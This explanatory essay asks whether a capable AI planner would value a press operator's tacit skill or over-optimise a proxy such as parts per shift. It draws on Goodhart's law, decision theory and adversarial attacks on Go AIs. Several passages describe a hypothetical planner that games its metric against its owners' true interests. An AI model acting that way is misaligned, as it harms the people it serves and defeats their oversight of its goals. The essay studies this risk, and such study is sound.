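# Would capable AI planners value expertise that cannot be written down, or over-optimise what they can measure?

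## What is the disagreement about?

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses but cannot fully put into words or rules. Much of what experienced workers know is tacit. People who write about advanced AI disagree about what a very capable AI planner would do with this knowledge. Some expect the planner to recognise the value of skilled people and make use of them. Others expect it to keep optimising the quantities it can measure, long after they have stopped tracking anything its owners want.

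Suppose an AI system plans production and maintenance at a plant that stamps metal parts. It has records of every part made and every stoppage and repair, with times and costs. An operator who has worked the same presses for thirty years can tell when one is about to fail. She stops it, and more often than not the mechanic who opens it up finds something wrong. When he asks how she knew, she says it sounded off. The records include her stoppages but not what she heard. The planner has to decide whether to keep her and whether to let her go on stopping presses on her own judgement.

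The optimistic prediction is that the planner keeps her. Presses break down less often on her shifts, and a good planner would notice this pattern and value her work without knowing how she prevents breakdowns. It might put trainees next to her, or fit microphones to the presses and train a detector on the times she stops them.

On the pessimistic prediction, the planner's goal is some figure such as parts per shift. Each stoppage lowers that day's figure, while the breakdowns she prevents never happen and so don't appear in the records. The planner therefore retires her, and the figure rises. The planner then tries to raise it further, in ways that have less and less to do with running a sound factory.

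The operator is made up, but the economist Michael Piore describes workers much like her in *Tacit Knowledge and the Future of Work*. In the plants he visited, the engineers who designed a new machine usually installed it and ran it at first, then handed it over to workers with less schooling. Those workers came to understand the machine differently from the engineers, found it very hard to explain what they were doing, and often altered the equipment as they went. Piore also recalls the "Horndal effect", named after a Swedish ironworks where productivity rose by about two per cent a year for fifteen years with no additional capital investment. The economist Kenneth Arrow attributed the rise to learning by doing. A planner with Horndal's complete accounts would have seen the improvement but found no investment to explain it.

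No single text sets the two positions against each other, and the people on one side were mostly not answering the people on the other. The optimistic side draws on work about superintelligent agents, much of it written to correct people who imagine a very intelligent machine making silly mistakes. The pessimistic side draws on work about measurable objectives in AI training. In *What failure looks like*, a well-known statement of the pessimistic view, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that machine learning will make people better at getting "what we can measure", and that the result could be a slow-rolling catastrophe. An older literature on central planning lies behind both positions. In it, the economist Friedrich Hayek and the political scientist James C. Scott argued that planners fail when they cannot draw on local knowledge. Scott used the word *metis* for the practical,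 local skill that people gain from long experience of changing conditions.

### What the operator knows

In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who had turned to philosophy, started from the remark that there are "things that we know but cannot tell." His first example is riding a bicycle. A cyclist can keep his balance with no idea, or an entirely wrong idea, of how he does it. Polanyi argues that people know some things by attending to them and other things only by relying on them while attending to something else. The cyclist attends to the ride and relies on many small muscular adjustments. If he turned his full attention to the adjustments, he would no longer be able to ride.

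Recognition works the same way on Polanyi's account, and it is closer to what the operator does. People can read moods in a face but can say only vaguely which signs they go by. A medical student can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but the knowledge is useless until they learn to apply it at the bedside. The operator likewise attends to the condition of the press while relying on sounds and vibrations that she may never have noticed separately.

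Polanyi also reports an experiment that gives reason to doubt that interviewing the operator would be enough. Two psychologists, Lazarus and McCleary, briefly showed people a series of nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon came to anticipate the shock when one of those syllables appeared, but they named the wrong syllables when the experimenters questioned them. If the operator is like them, she might sincerely tell the planner that she goes by the pitch of the motor when she actually relies on something else, and a rule based on her account would be wrong.

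Tacit knowledge may later be put into words, at least in part. Polanyi grants that motion studies can identify some of the movements in a skill, and that somebody may work out how cyclists balance. He claims that people can have a skill before anyone can explain it. He adds that motion studies are always incomplete, because a learner who has practised each movement separately must still discover the knack of combining them.

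How hard tacit knowledge is to put into words depends on why it is tacit. The sociologist Harry Collins distinguishes three reasons in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*.

Relational tacit knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason", such as because someone is keeping a secret or does not realise what the other person needs to hear. Collins found a lot of it in the 1970s among British scientists trying to copy a new type of laser. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* reports that nobody succeeded from written sources alone, and that every success involved personal contact with someone who had the missing knowledge.

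Somatic tacit knowledge comes from the workings of the body and brain, and the standard example is balancing on a bicycle. Collins thinks science can in principle spell it out. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and a person acquires it by taking part in that society. In his example of a master baker, machines can take over much of the work, but judging how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable requires collective knowledge. Collins sees no way to make such knowledge explicit by building on what anyone knows now, though he does not rule out that someone eventually will.

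He also insists that the three usually occur together, and the operator probably has all of them. Her ability to hear a worn bearing is somatic. She may also have relational knowledge, such as that the night shift overloads the fourth press, which she has told no one because no one asked. Her sense of how much risk justifies a stoppage, in this plant and with these colleagues, is at least partly collective.

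The night-shift example shows where tacit knowledge shades into facts that are merely undocumented. In the strict sense, knowledge is tacit only if the person who has it could not simply say it if asked. If the records omit that the fourth press got a second-hand motor in March, the right person can supply that fact in a sentence when asked. Collins's relational category includes many such cases. The operator could not convey the sound of the bearing by answering a question. This difference is important for evidence about AI, because a test of whether an AI agent asks a colleague for a missing fact measures something much easier than learning what the operator hears.

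According to Polanyi's formula for balancing on a bicycle, the rider must steer a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of imbalance. No human rides by calculating this, but a robot might, and Collins concludes that this part of cycling is "not quite so tacit after all." *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that he has changed the subject, since a robot's success at the task doesn't change the way a human knows how to ride. That seems right as philosophy, but a planner may care only about the task. If a vibration sensor predicts failures as well as the factory operator does, the planner can get the benefit of her skill without anybody having put it into words.

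### What the planner wants

In this debate, a planner is any person, organisation or AI system that compares courses of action by their predicted results and chooses among them. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, a page from an online reference work on AI alignment, lists this trait as "consequentialism". A ministry or a plant manager with a spreadsheet can be a planner.

The strictest standard in use for "capable" comes from Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*. An agent is efficient, relative to some observer and within some domain, if the observer cannot predict its errors or think of a strategy that would serve the agent's goals better than the one it picks. A modern chess program is efficient relative to an ordinary player, so if it makes an odd move, the player should conclude that the move is good. Corporations are not efficient in this sense. According to Arbital,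 a company's share price often jumps when it stops making a mistake that outsiders had recognised for years. No agent is known to be efficient outside very limited domains, so in practice capability is a matter of degree, with efficiency at the top of the scale.

Under the definition, a strategy is good if it satisfies the agent's own preferences. A planner that wants only more parts per shift can therefore be arbitrarily capable, because its capability is measured by how well it achieves that goal.

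Parts per shift is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what somebody wants. Designers use proxies because the real goal is often hard to measure. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) treats the objective on which an AI system trains as at best a proxy for the true one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) sets out the problem with proxies in simple mathematical terms. Write M for the proxy, V for the value of the outcome and π for a plan. Even if the records show a positive correlation between M and V, the plan π with the highest expected M need not have the highest expected V, because the correlation describes only outcomes that have already occurred and maximising M involves searching for new ones.

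Some invented figures show how this can go wrong in the factory. Each part earns $10. The plant makes 960 parts a week with the operator's stoppages and 1,000 without them, which comes to $480,000 and $500,000 over a fifty-week year. But without the stoppages it ruins one press a year, and replacing it costs $60,000, which comes out of a different budget. That reduces the $500,000 to $440,000. A planner that maximises parts will choose the worse plan, and years of data will seem to support it, because parts and profit both depend on orders and so have risen together.

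Goodhart's law is the general principle that a proxy tends to stop tracking what is wanted once somebody optimises it. According to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse when policymakers used them for control, and Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its familiar form, that a measure which becomes a target is no longer a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) splits it into four mechanisms.

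Researchers also disagree about how much damage optimising a proxy does. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a formal result that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a proxy will bring about catastrophe unless its designers have specified the proxy in astronomical detail. It also shows that if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, even a crude proxy can leave people better off than before. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* is more cautious, and holds that the effect depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment. Goodhart's law is therefore a tendency rather than a strict law.

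### Four conditions for using what she knows

Whether the planner makes use of the operator depends on four conditions: awareness, detection, access and motive. Both sides tend to conflate them, so it helps to consider them separately, although none of the sources above divides the question this way.

Awareness means knowing that tacit knowledge matters in general. This is easy for an AI to acquire, because Polanyi's argument is in print and is very likely in the training data of any language model trained on a large share of the world's text.

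Detection means noticing that such knowledge matters in this plant, with this operator. This is harder than accepting that it exists, because a planner can agree with everything Polanyi wrote and still mistake the operator for a worker who stops presses too often. The records may help if they show who was on shift at each breakdown. Otherwise, the planner has to observe the plant directly or run a trial.

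Access means being able to obtain the knowledge or use it where it is. The planner may know exactly what the operator is worth and still be unable to replace her. Interviews may produce false rules, as the shock experiment suggests, and apprenticeship takes years. She may also refuse to help train the detector that would put her out of work. Often the easiest way to use her knowledge is to keep her on the line with the authority to stop a press, because then no one has to extract it.

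A planner has a motive to value an expert's knowledge if that knowledge helps it achieve one of its goals. It can meet all the other conditions and still dismiss the expert if doing so would not hinder any of its goals.

Optimists usually argue that if a human can see a skilled operator's value after five minutes' thought, a more capable planner will see it too. This is a strong reply to the worry that such a planner would simply overlook skilled labour. Pessimists are mostly concerned with access and motive. Knowledge that nobody can turn into a number is hard to include in a comparison of plans, and a planner whose goal is a number has little reason to try. The two sides can both be right about the same machine, because it could recognise the operator's value and still lack the means or motive to account for it.

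The division is not exact. Efficiency affects access somewhat, because any human can think of the strategy "keep the operator", and an efficient planner must do at least as well as that by its own goals. Motive also affects detection, since a planner has no reason to run a trial whose result could not change its choice. Even a planner with the narrow goal of maximising output should keep her if breakdowns would lose more output than her stoppages do, because a broken press makes no parts. The two sides disagree mainly about cases where her skill protects something that the planner's figure leaves out, such as whether a part that passes inspection will crack two years later.

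## Why expect a capable planner to value knowledge it cannot state?

The optimistic prediction is mostly a reply to critics who say, for example, that an AI planner will retire the press operator because the records omit her skill, and that this will be a mistake. Arbital answers such predictions with the example of a machine designed only to maximise paperclips. Someone expects the machine to follow strategy X, but thinks strategy Y would produce more paperclips. If the machine is at least as good as that person at finding strategies, it has already considered Y, so it won't follow X unless the person has overrated Y or underrated X.

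Applied to the factory, the argument has four steps:

1. A human critic can work out that retiring the operator would cost the planner more than it saves.
2. The planner can think of every strategy the critic can, and judges them at least as well.
3. The critic's reasoning is therefore available to the planner before it decides.
4. The planner keeps her, or does something that serves its goals at least as well.

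She could still lose her job, because if a detector trained on her stoppages works as well as she does, the critic cannot offer a better plan.

### Efficient at what, and compared with whom?

The argument relies on efficiency, which Arbital divides into two kinds. Instrumental efficiency concerns strategies, and the argument's second step assumes it. Epistemic efficiency concerns beliefs, and means that an observer cannot predict the direction of the agent's errors. A superintelligence may not know how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but nobody should expect to know beforehand that its estimate will be 10% too high, because the agent could use the same reasoning to correct the estimate.

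This kind of correction is useful for tacit knowledge because it doesn't require understanding what the experts know. Suppose planners who work from records undervalue experienced workers by a tenth on average. A planner that has read about this can add the tenth back, though it may still be wrong about a particular worker. Arbital compares efficient estimates to the short-run prices of heavily traded shares, which can be badly wrong even though hardly anyone can reliably say in which direction.

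The critic's plan also has to be better by the planner's own preferences, and a planner can understand a goal without wanting it. Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* suggests picturing the paperclip machine as a device that looks ahead to the result of every possible action and outputs whichever leads to the most paperclips. There would be no point in telling that device that people are productive, because its output depends only on whether more paperclips exist at the end with the people or without them.

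People who use the argument seldom say which observer they have in mind, although the conclusion depends on it. A fully epistemically efficient agent must be able to learn a model of the world at least as accurate as any human's, including the operator's. A planner that is efficient relative to her can already tell when a press is about to fail, so it doesn't need her. The argument supports keeping her only if the planner matches the critic at judging staff but can't match her at judging presses, in which case it has to estimate the value of knowledge it lacks.

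### What a veteran's opinion is worth

The value of information is how much a decision's expected result improves if the planner learns something before choosing. Suppose the plant can switch to a new process that earns 100 if it works and loses 50 if it fails, while the old process earns 20 for certain. According to the records, the new process has a 60% chance of working. Its expected result is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50 = 40, so a planner with only the records switches.

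A veteran at the plant looks over the new process and says whether it will work. If it will, she says so 80% of the time, and if it won't, she says that 80% of the time as well. Bayes's theorem gives the planner these figures:

| Her verdict | Chance she gives it | Chance the process works | Expected result of switching | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It will work | 56% | 86% | 78.6 | Switch |
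| It will fail | 44% | 27% | −9.1 | Keep the old process, for 20 |

The expected result of asking her first is 0.56 × 78.6 + 0.44 × 20 = 52.8. This is 12.8 higher than without asking, so the planner should be willing to give up as much as 12.8 to ask her.

If the planner rates her accuracy at only 60%, a prediction of failure lowers the chance of success from 60% to 50%. Switching still has an expected result of 25, which beats 20, so the planner switches whatever she says. Her advice tells it something about the process but is worth nothing because it doesn't change the decision. With these payoffs, her advice becomes useful above an accuracy of about 63%, and a perfect forecaster would be worth 28. A veteran who was right only 20% of the time would be worth 12.8 again, because the planner could do the opposite of what she said.

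The calculation doesn't use the expert's reasons, so the planner needs only a record of how often she is right. Ahmed and Salow make the same point in *Don't Look Now* with a racing tip. The person placing the bet needs some opinion of how often the tipster is right, but doesn't need to know how the tipster picks horses. Decision analysts had worked this out by 1974, when Morris's *Decision Analysis Expert Use* treated an expert's opinion as evidence to combine with one's own and considered how to put a monetary value on an expert.

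But the answer depends on what the planner counts. Suppose a failed process damages equipment, but the −50 comes out of another department's budget and the planner counts a failure as 0. The veteran is still right 80% of the time. When she predicts failure, the planner still expects 27 from switching, which is more than 20, so it switches whatever she predicts. Her advice is now worth nothing to the planner, and the plant's expected result is 40 instead of 52.8.

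A planner that underrates her makes the same loss for a different reason, but it can correct its estimate by checking her record. If it thinks her accuracy is equally likely to be 80% or 60%, it should treat her as 70% accurate, which makes her advice worth 5.2. If it first found out which figure is right, her advice would be worth 12.8 half the time and nothing the other half, or 6.4 on average. Checking her record therefore adds a small gain, 1.2 on average, to each decision of this kind for as long as she works there.

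### Why free evidence should never hurt

The veteran's case is an instance of a general result that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. He proved that an ideal Bayesian agent never lowers its expected utility by taking in free evidence before it chooses. Such an agent gives every possibility a definite probability, revises those probabilities correctly on new evidence, and picks the act with the highest expected utility. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea back to an earlier, unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

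The proof compares two ways of choosing. Write e for the result of an observation, P(e) for its probability, and EU(a | e) for the expected utility of act a once the agent knows e. An agent that chooses now must take one act for every possible e, whereas an agent that looks first can take the best act for each:

max over a of Σ P(e) · EU(a | e) ≤ Σ P(e) · max over a of EU(a | e)

In the veteran's case, the left side is 40 and the right side is 52.8. Ahmed and Salow compare the agent to a government that may set a different tax regime in each state. That government can always do at least as well as one that must use a single regime, because it can choose the same regime everywhere. The two sides are equal only if one act is best whatever the agent observes, as with the veteran rated at 60%.

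Good's proof treats evidence as a statement that the agent learns for certain, which seems to exclude the sort of thing the operator hears. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, shows that the result holds without this assumption, building on work by Paul Graves later published as *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*. An agent may have no words for what it is about to experience, but it can still consider how the experience might change its probabilities. The theorem holds if the agent trusts the experience in a specific sense. For example, if it imagines ending up 90% sure that a press is failing, it must now think that the press would be failing in 90% of such cases. Skyrms needs no other condition on the experience itself. A planner can therefore have good reason to value evidence that neither it nor the expert can describe, as long as it has grounds for that trust, which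 a track record can supply.

The remaining assumptions are more demanding than they look. "Free" excludes every cost, including time, missed opportunities and a veteran's salary. The observation also must not change the thing observed. Skyrms gives the example of an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello checks that a match is dry by lighting it, which uses it up. In a factory, an operator who finds out that the planner is scoring her stoppages may begin to stop only the presses she is sure about, so the planner would be measuring more timid behaviour than she showed before.

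The agent must also be certain that it will handle the evidence correctly. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth imagines a charming stranger at a racetrack who offers an opinion on the horses. A listener who is sure they will weigh the remark correctly loses nothing by hearing it. But a listener who thinks the stranger might talk them into a bad bet can be rational to walk away, and Neth argues that no agent should be completely certain of its own future reasoning. This gives a planner a reason to prefer the veteran's bare verdict to her explanation. The planner can score the verdict against what happened, and an explanation would give her, or anyone else with an interest in persuading the planner, more chance to mislead it.

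Inexact perception causes a subtler difficulty. Ahmed and Salow imagine an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in any of sixty directions. An observer who glances at it can tell where the hand points only to within one place either way. If the hand is at 53, the observer cannot rule out 52 or 54, so thinks "even" twice as likely as "odd" and will lose a bet on it. The observer favours the wrong answer at every position, so on this account of perception someone about to bet on odd or even does better not to look. Much expert perception may be inexact in this way. A planner that records only whether the operator stopped the press largely avoids the problem, because it can be sure whether she did.

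Good's theorem also assumes that the planner has definite probabilities. Bradley and Steele (2016) show in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* that it does not carry over to agents with imprecise beliefs, such as a planner that can only put the chance of the process working between 40% and 70%. Real planners often know no more than this. The theorem still gives planners a strong reason to want an expert's opinion, but it doesn't guarantee that every real planner will benefit from one.

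### Where the track record comes from

Following the veteran's advice can prevent a planner from collecting the evidence needed to check her 80% figure. Whenever she predicts failure and the plant keeps the old process, nobody finds out whether the new one would have worked. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. The press operator is easier to assess because a mechanic opens each machine she stops.

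Even with a full record, the planner has to work out how much of her judgement is new to it. *Combining Expert Judgments*, which builds on Morris's framework, derives a rule for a well-calibrated expert, which is to multiply her probabilities by one's own and rescale the results to add up to one. The 86% in the table is calculated the same way, by weighing 0.6 × 0.8 against 0.4 × 0.2. *Calibration and the Aggregation of Probabilities* objects that the rule gives the planner no way to express how far the expert's assessment depends on the same information as its own. If the veteran formed her view by reading the plant's records, multiplying counts those records twice. The example of the 80% veteran avoids this problem only by assuming that her errors have nothing to do with the records.

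A planner can test whether an expert adds new information without modelling how the expert thinks. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) ran such a test on doctors' decisions about whether to admit 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with gastrointestinal bleeding. A standard risk score calculated from nine facts about each patient could be used to make the same decision, and was arguably more accurate overall. Admitting everyone who scored above 1 was right 60% of the time, against 55% for the doctors, and the two were nearly equally good at catching the patients who needed care.

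The researchers then paired patients who were identical on all nine facts and asked what would happen if the patients in each pair swapped admission decisions. If the doctors knew nothing beyond the nine facts, a swap should help about as often as it hurts. In 1,000 matched pairs, 42 swaps would have added errors, 2 would have removed them, and the rest would have made no difference. The doctors were using something the score did not contain, even though the score was a better guide on average. A planner that compared only accuracy would have dismissed the doctors' judgment and lost this information.

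However, the test cannot show that the doctors' knowledge was tacit. For example, the score omits whether a patient takes blood thinners, which a doctor can find out by asking and then write down. Richer records might have captured much of the doctors' advantage. Whether an expert's knowledge is tacit hardly affects a planner's decision about keeping her, because she is useful either way, but it is important for judging whether better records could replace her.

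Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, turn the test into a method for deciding when to use an expert's judgement. They sort cases into groups within which no model of a chosen type can predict the outcome much better than chance, then check whether the expert's judgement tracks the outcome inside each group. If it does, a simple formula based on her judgement alone beats every model of that type. Otherwise, the method gives her judgement no weight. Although the algorithms did better than the doctors on average at diagnosing collapsed lungs from X-rays, human judgement could improve the predictions for nearly 30% of patients, and the method could identify those patients in advance. This is about as close as anyone has come to the planner the optimists describe. But the method needs many past cases with both the expert's verdict and the true outcome,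 which a factory with one veteran and a few process changes a year will not have.

### Does capability bring efficiency?

The argument so far assumes an idealised planner, but real agents, including companies, are efficient only in narrow domains, if at all. If companies matched this ideal, as Arbital points out, a customer could get the best nuclear plant anyone can imagine just by writing a good enough contract. A firm may employ hundreds of people who know that it undervalues its experienced workers and still keep undervaluing them, because those people don't make the decisions. An AI planner made up of many agents with separate tasks could have the same problem.

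In a comment on the same Arbital page, Paul Christiano accepts that companies are not superintelligent by this definition but doubts that the definition settles much. He argues that efficiency is sufficient for many interesting things but necessary for almost none of them. Few arguments about superintelligence need a system that is smarter than people in every way, and as a first step he is willing to assume only a system that is efficient relative to an average college graduate. A commenter replies that efficiency is extremely plausible given enough cognitive power, but grants that it is "often overpowered as an assumption for the conclusion being offered."

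Christiano's point supports both sides. Optimists can assume much less than full efficiency, since a planner needs only ordinary good sense about staff to see that it should check an expert's record before dismissing her. But an AI system can be good enough for a company to put it in charge of a factory and still lack that good sense, because its abilities may be very uneven and its owners are likely to judge it by its average results.

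Another commenter on the page offers a short proof that a superintelligence must be efficient at everything. Suppose it made an error that humans could predict. A superintelligence by definition predicts its own remaining errors better than humans do, so it could predict this one too. It would correct any bias it knew about, so the error cannot exist. The proof depends heavily on its definition, which counts an agent as a superintelligence only if it already excels at finding its own mistakes. It also assumes that an agent that knows about a bias can get rid of it.

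Experience with Go programs casts doubt on that second assumption. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent that beat KataGo, a program far stronger than any human, in more than 97% of games. The opponent was not good at Go but lured KataGo into serious blunders, mostly by getting it to misjudge groups of stones that form a ring, a shape amateurs easily learn to recognise. Human experts learned to do the same without a computer's help. KataGo's developers then added such positions to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, found that a version from May 2024 still lost 56% of its games to a newly trained opponent, even with a very large amount of search per move. They also put a KataGo network through nine rounds of attack and defence. A fresh opponent, trained with less than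 5% of the computing power used for the defended network, then beat it 81% of the time when the network searched less but still enough to play at a superhuman level.

Trusting every odd move by KataGo, as an ordinary player should with a chess program, would sometimes have been a mistake, even though KataGo was superhuman by any average measure. KataGo differs from a planner that knows its own faults, because only its developers knew about the weakness, and KataGo could not use that knowledge to choose to play more carefully. A general planner could adopt a rule such as "ask the operator before overruling a stoppage." The rule works only if the planner recognises the situations it covers, and experiments are needed to find out whether AI agents do. A planner that knows in general that it undervalues experts has awareness, in the sense used earlier, but may still fail to detect when it is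 doing so.

### Does chaos favour the person on the spot?

Some things are hard to predict at any level of intelligence. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) bases this claim on chaotic systems, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. Weather forecasts, for example, become worse than historical averages after about ten days. Better measurement helps only a little. If an error doubles every day, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely adds about ten days of useful forecast.

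Chaos favours frequent correction over long, fixed plans, but this doesn't necessarily mean leaving decisions to the people on the spot. An operator who listens to a press all day doesn't need a forecast of its condition next month. However, a planner with sensors can check the press every second and revise its plan each time. The advantage belongs to whoever or whatever has current information and can act on it quickly, which might be the operator this year and a microphone wired to a cut-off switch the next. A capable planner could work this out and delegate the power to stop a press. In any case, nobody has shown that stamping presses behave chaotically over the periods that matter to the operator, and a worn bearing that she can hear before it fails gives a usable warning.

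Planning can also work despite a good deal of unpredictability. Heninger and Johnson note that the statistics of a chaotic system often stay predictable when its exact course does not. A planner may not know which presses will fail in March but still know that about three will, which is enough to order the spare parts. In some systems even the statistics change unpredictably, which makes the planner's averages unreliable. The veteran's track record would also become less useful, because an 80% success rate under old conditions may be a poor guide to how she will do under new ones. The planner would have to give more weight to her recent verdicts and keep checking them, with fewer cases to judge her by.

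## How does optimising a measure damage what it leaves out?

If a planner's measure of success omits the cost of a failed process, a veteran worker's ability to predict the failure does not improve the planner's score. The planner also has a reason to change the plant where she works, because optimising a measure moves time and money towards what is measured. The harm depends mostly on how the measure differs from what the owners want and how hard the planner optimises it.

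### Four ways a measure stops tracking the goal

Manheim and Garrabrant describe a regulator who has a goal G but cannot act on it directly, so the regulator picks states of the world in which a metric M is high. In the factory, G is the plant's long-run worth to its owners and M is parts per shift. They distinguish four forms of Goodhart's law (regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial), and several often occur at once.

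In regressional Goodhart, the simplest kind, the metric equals the goal plus random noise, so the highest score is partly due to luck. Suppose the planner tries fifty shift schedules for a week each and keeps the one that made the most parts. That schedule is probably good, but probably also had a lucky week. If luck causes as much variation in output as the real differences between schedules, and both follow bell curves, a schedule that made 100 parts more than the mean in its trial will, on average, beat the mean by only 50 parts in later weeks. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact metric. It is also mild, because the top schedule is still the best choice if all fifty had equally long trials, and a planner that knows how noisy a week's output is can lower its estimate accordingly.

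Extremal Goodhart occurs when the planner pushes the metric outside its observed range. Suppose the presses have always run at 40 to 50 strokes a minute, and within that range faster running has meant more profit. The planner sets them to 70. Wear rises steeply with speed, so it may be negligible at 50 but severe at 70, and a simple model that fitted the old data no longer fits. Or the lubricant may break down above a certain temperature, starting a different process that does not appear in the old records. The operator's ability to judge a press by its sound is limited in a similar way, because she has never heard one run at 70.

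Causal Goodhart comes from the planner's own intervention. In the plant's records, parts and profit rise together because both depend on orders. If the planner raises output without new orders, that link disappears and the warehouse fills up. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, someone uses a wind-speed model to site windmills, which then slow the wind. The crudest case is manipulating the metric itself, as when a teacher raises grades without teaching anything. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* concludes that a proxy needs validating under the pressures and interventions it will guide. By that standard, years of ordinary production records are weak evidence that parts per shift is a good proxy, because nobody was trying to raise the figure regardless of the consequences.

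Adversarial Goodhart occurs when someone with different goals exploits the measure. If the owners pay section heads by parts per shift, the section heads can switch to whichever part is quickest to stamp. Similarly, a supplier who knows the planner buys the press with the highest rated speed can build presses that reach that speed only in the test.

Which form applies depends on the planner's goal. A planner whose goal is G, and which uses M as a guide, can work out much of this itself, so the optimists' argument about capable planners partly applies here. It can discount lucky weeks, distrust extrapolation and check why two figures moved together. But a planner whose goal is M makes no mistake by its own standard when it fills the warehouse. In that case the owners are the regulator and the planner is the agent with different goals. More capability then helps it find ways to raise M that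 the owners never considered.

### When is the damage mild, and when is it severe?

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, write the metric as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy between the two. They model optimisation as keeping only the cases where M exceeds a threshold m, and work out how the average G of those cases changes as m rises.

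If G and ξ follow bell curves, the average G of the selected cases is approximately

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × m

for large m, where a is the variance of G, b is the variance of ξ and c is their covariance. With equal variances and no covariance the fraction is one half, which is the discount on the lucky schedule. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that as m rises, the correlation between M and G among the selected cases shrinks to nothing, but G itself keeps rising if its variance is larger than that of ξ. They call this benign. A planner in the benign case would see its metric lose its power to tell good plans from better ones and would still be right to have followed it.

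With a = 1, b = 9 and c = −2, the fraction is −1/6, so a higher score predicts a worse plant. For this to happen, the discrepancy must have a large variance and tend to grow as the goal shrinks. This could easily be true of a factory, because every hour taken from maintenance can go into making parts.

Optimising the measure does more damage when the discrepancy has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example in which G has a light tail, ξ has a heavy one, and large discrepancies tend to go with small values of G. As the threshold rises, the average G falls towards its minimum of zero. In one version, each doubling of the threshold cuts the average to a quarter. For example, if a part counter sometimes malfunctions when a press jams and records tens of thousands of parts, the shifts with the highest recorded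 output will mostly be ones in which a press jammed.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* draws a much stronger conclusion from this work, which is that developers cannot tell in advance when further optimisation will become harmful. It reasons that nobody can write down the true goal of a general-purpose AI system mathematically, so nobody can know how heavy the tail of the discrepancy between that goal and the measure is. The paper treats the severe case as a plausible default and calls for a principled limit on optimisation, such as stopping training early or restricting a model's capacity. This departs from the usual view that developers should fix a bad objective by improving it.

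The claim that the breaking point isn't known in advance seems right. The claim about the default is more of a judgement, because the theorems cover particular families of distributions and the example above assumes the link between large discrepancies and poor results. The theorems also describe what happens as the threshold grows without limit, but a plant has a limited number of hours each week. For a planner with limited resources, it is more useful to ask what it can give up to raise its score.

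### Effort moves to what somebody counts

Economists studied this trade-off in human workers long before anyone applied it to AI. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) discusses production workers who must both make parts and take care of their machines. If the employer pays per part, the workers may neglect or abuse the machines.

In their model, a worker divides effort between tasks. The employer cannot see the effort but sees a noisy measure of some of its results, and pays a fixed sum plus a bonus proportional to that measure. For the cases most relevant here, Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that the burden of effort on the worker depends only on the total, so more attention to one task makes attention to the others more burdensome. In these cases they also assume that the worker is willing to do a certain amount of work without a bonus, and up to that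 point doesn't mind how the employer divides it.

Suppose a job is worth nothing unless the worker does a task that can't be measured. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract of this type then has no bonus. With any bonus, an hour on the measured task earns more than an hour on the unmeasured one, so the worker spends every hour on the measured task and the job is worthless. Without a bonus, she works the hours she is willing to work and divides them as the employer asks. The result holds even for a worker who doesn't mind risk, and a more accurate measure of output would not change it.

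A second result concerns machines whose change in value nobody can measure. If the employer owns them, and some production combined with some upkeep is worth more than the best result from either alone, the employer should again pay a fixed wage. If the worker owns the machines, strong rewards for output can make sense, because she bears the loss if she wears them out. In less extreme cases a bonus can be worthwhile, but it should be smaller the more effort it draws away from unmeasured tasks.

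Holmstrom and Milgrom cite some evidence that firms behave this way. In the electronics industry, for example, the perceived difficulty of measuring an individual's sales was the best predictor of whether a firm used employed salespeople or independent agents. This fits the theory but doesn't test it directly, because firms might have other reasons to employ staff whose work is hard to measure.

They also show that employers can reduce the problem by dividing jobs differently. If one worker has the easily measured tasks and another has the rest, a strong bonus for the first does not draw effort away from the other tasks. In the factory, this supports giving the operator her own maintenance hours and the authority to stop a press, neither of which the planner can take away. These protections work even if the planner optimises only for the number of parts made.

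Replacing the bonus with a fixed wage is harder to imitate in an AI planner. It works for a salaried worker because she will follow instructions when she has no incentive to do otherwise. A planner that only maximises a figure would have no basis for preferring one plan to another if the figure were removed. An AI system that mainly follows instructions would be more like the salaried worker, and could divide its effort as the owners ask.

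### Ten hours between output and upkeep

Suppose a planner has ten hours to divide between output, which it measures, and upkeep, which it doesn't. The true value of a plan is √x + √y, where x is the hours spent on output and y is the hours spent on upkeep, so the first hours on either task add the most value. The best split is five hours each, which gives a value of 4.47. If the planner optimises x alone, it spends all ten hours on output, and the value falls to 3.16.

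Now suppose both tasks are essential, so the true value is x times y. The best split is again five and five, which gives 25. Optimising x alone gives 0, because it leaves y at 0.

The loss may not be visible at first. Suppose the plant starts with two hours on each task and six hours idle. The planner first uses up the idle time and then starts to cut upkeep:

| Hours on output | Hours on upkeep | Value if √x + √y | Value if x × y |
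|---|---|---|---|
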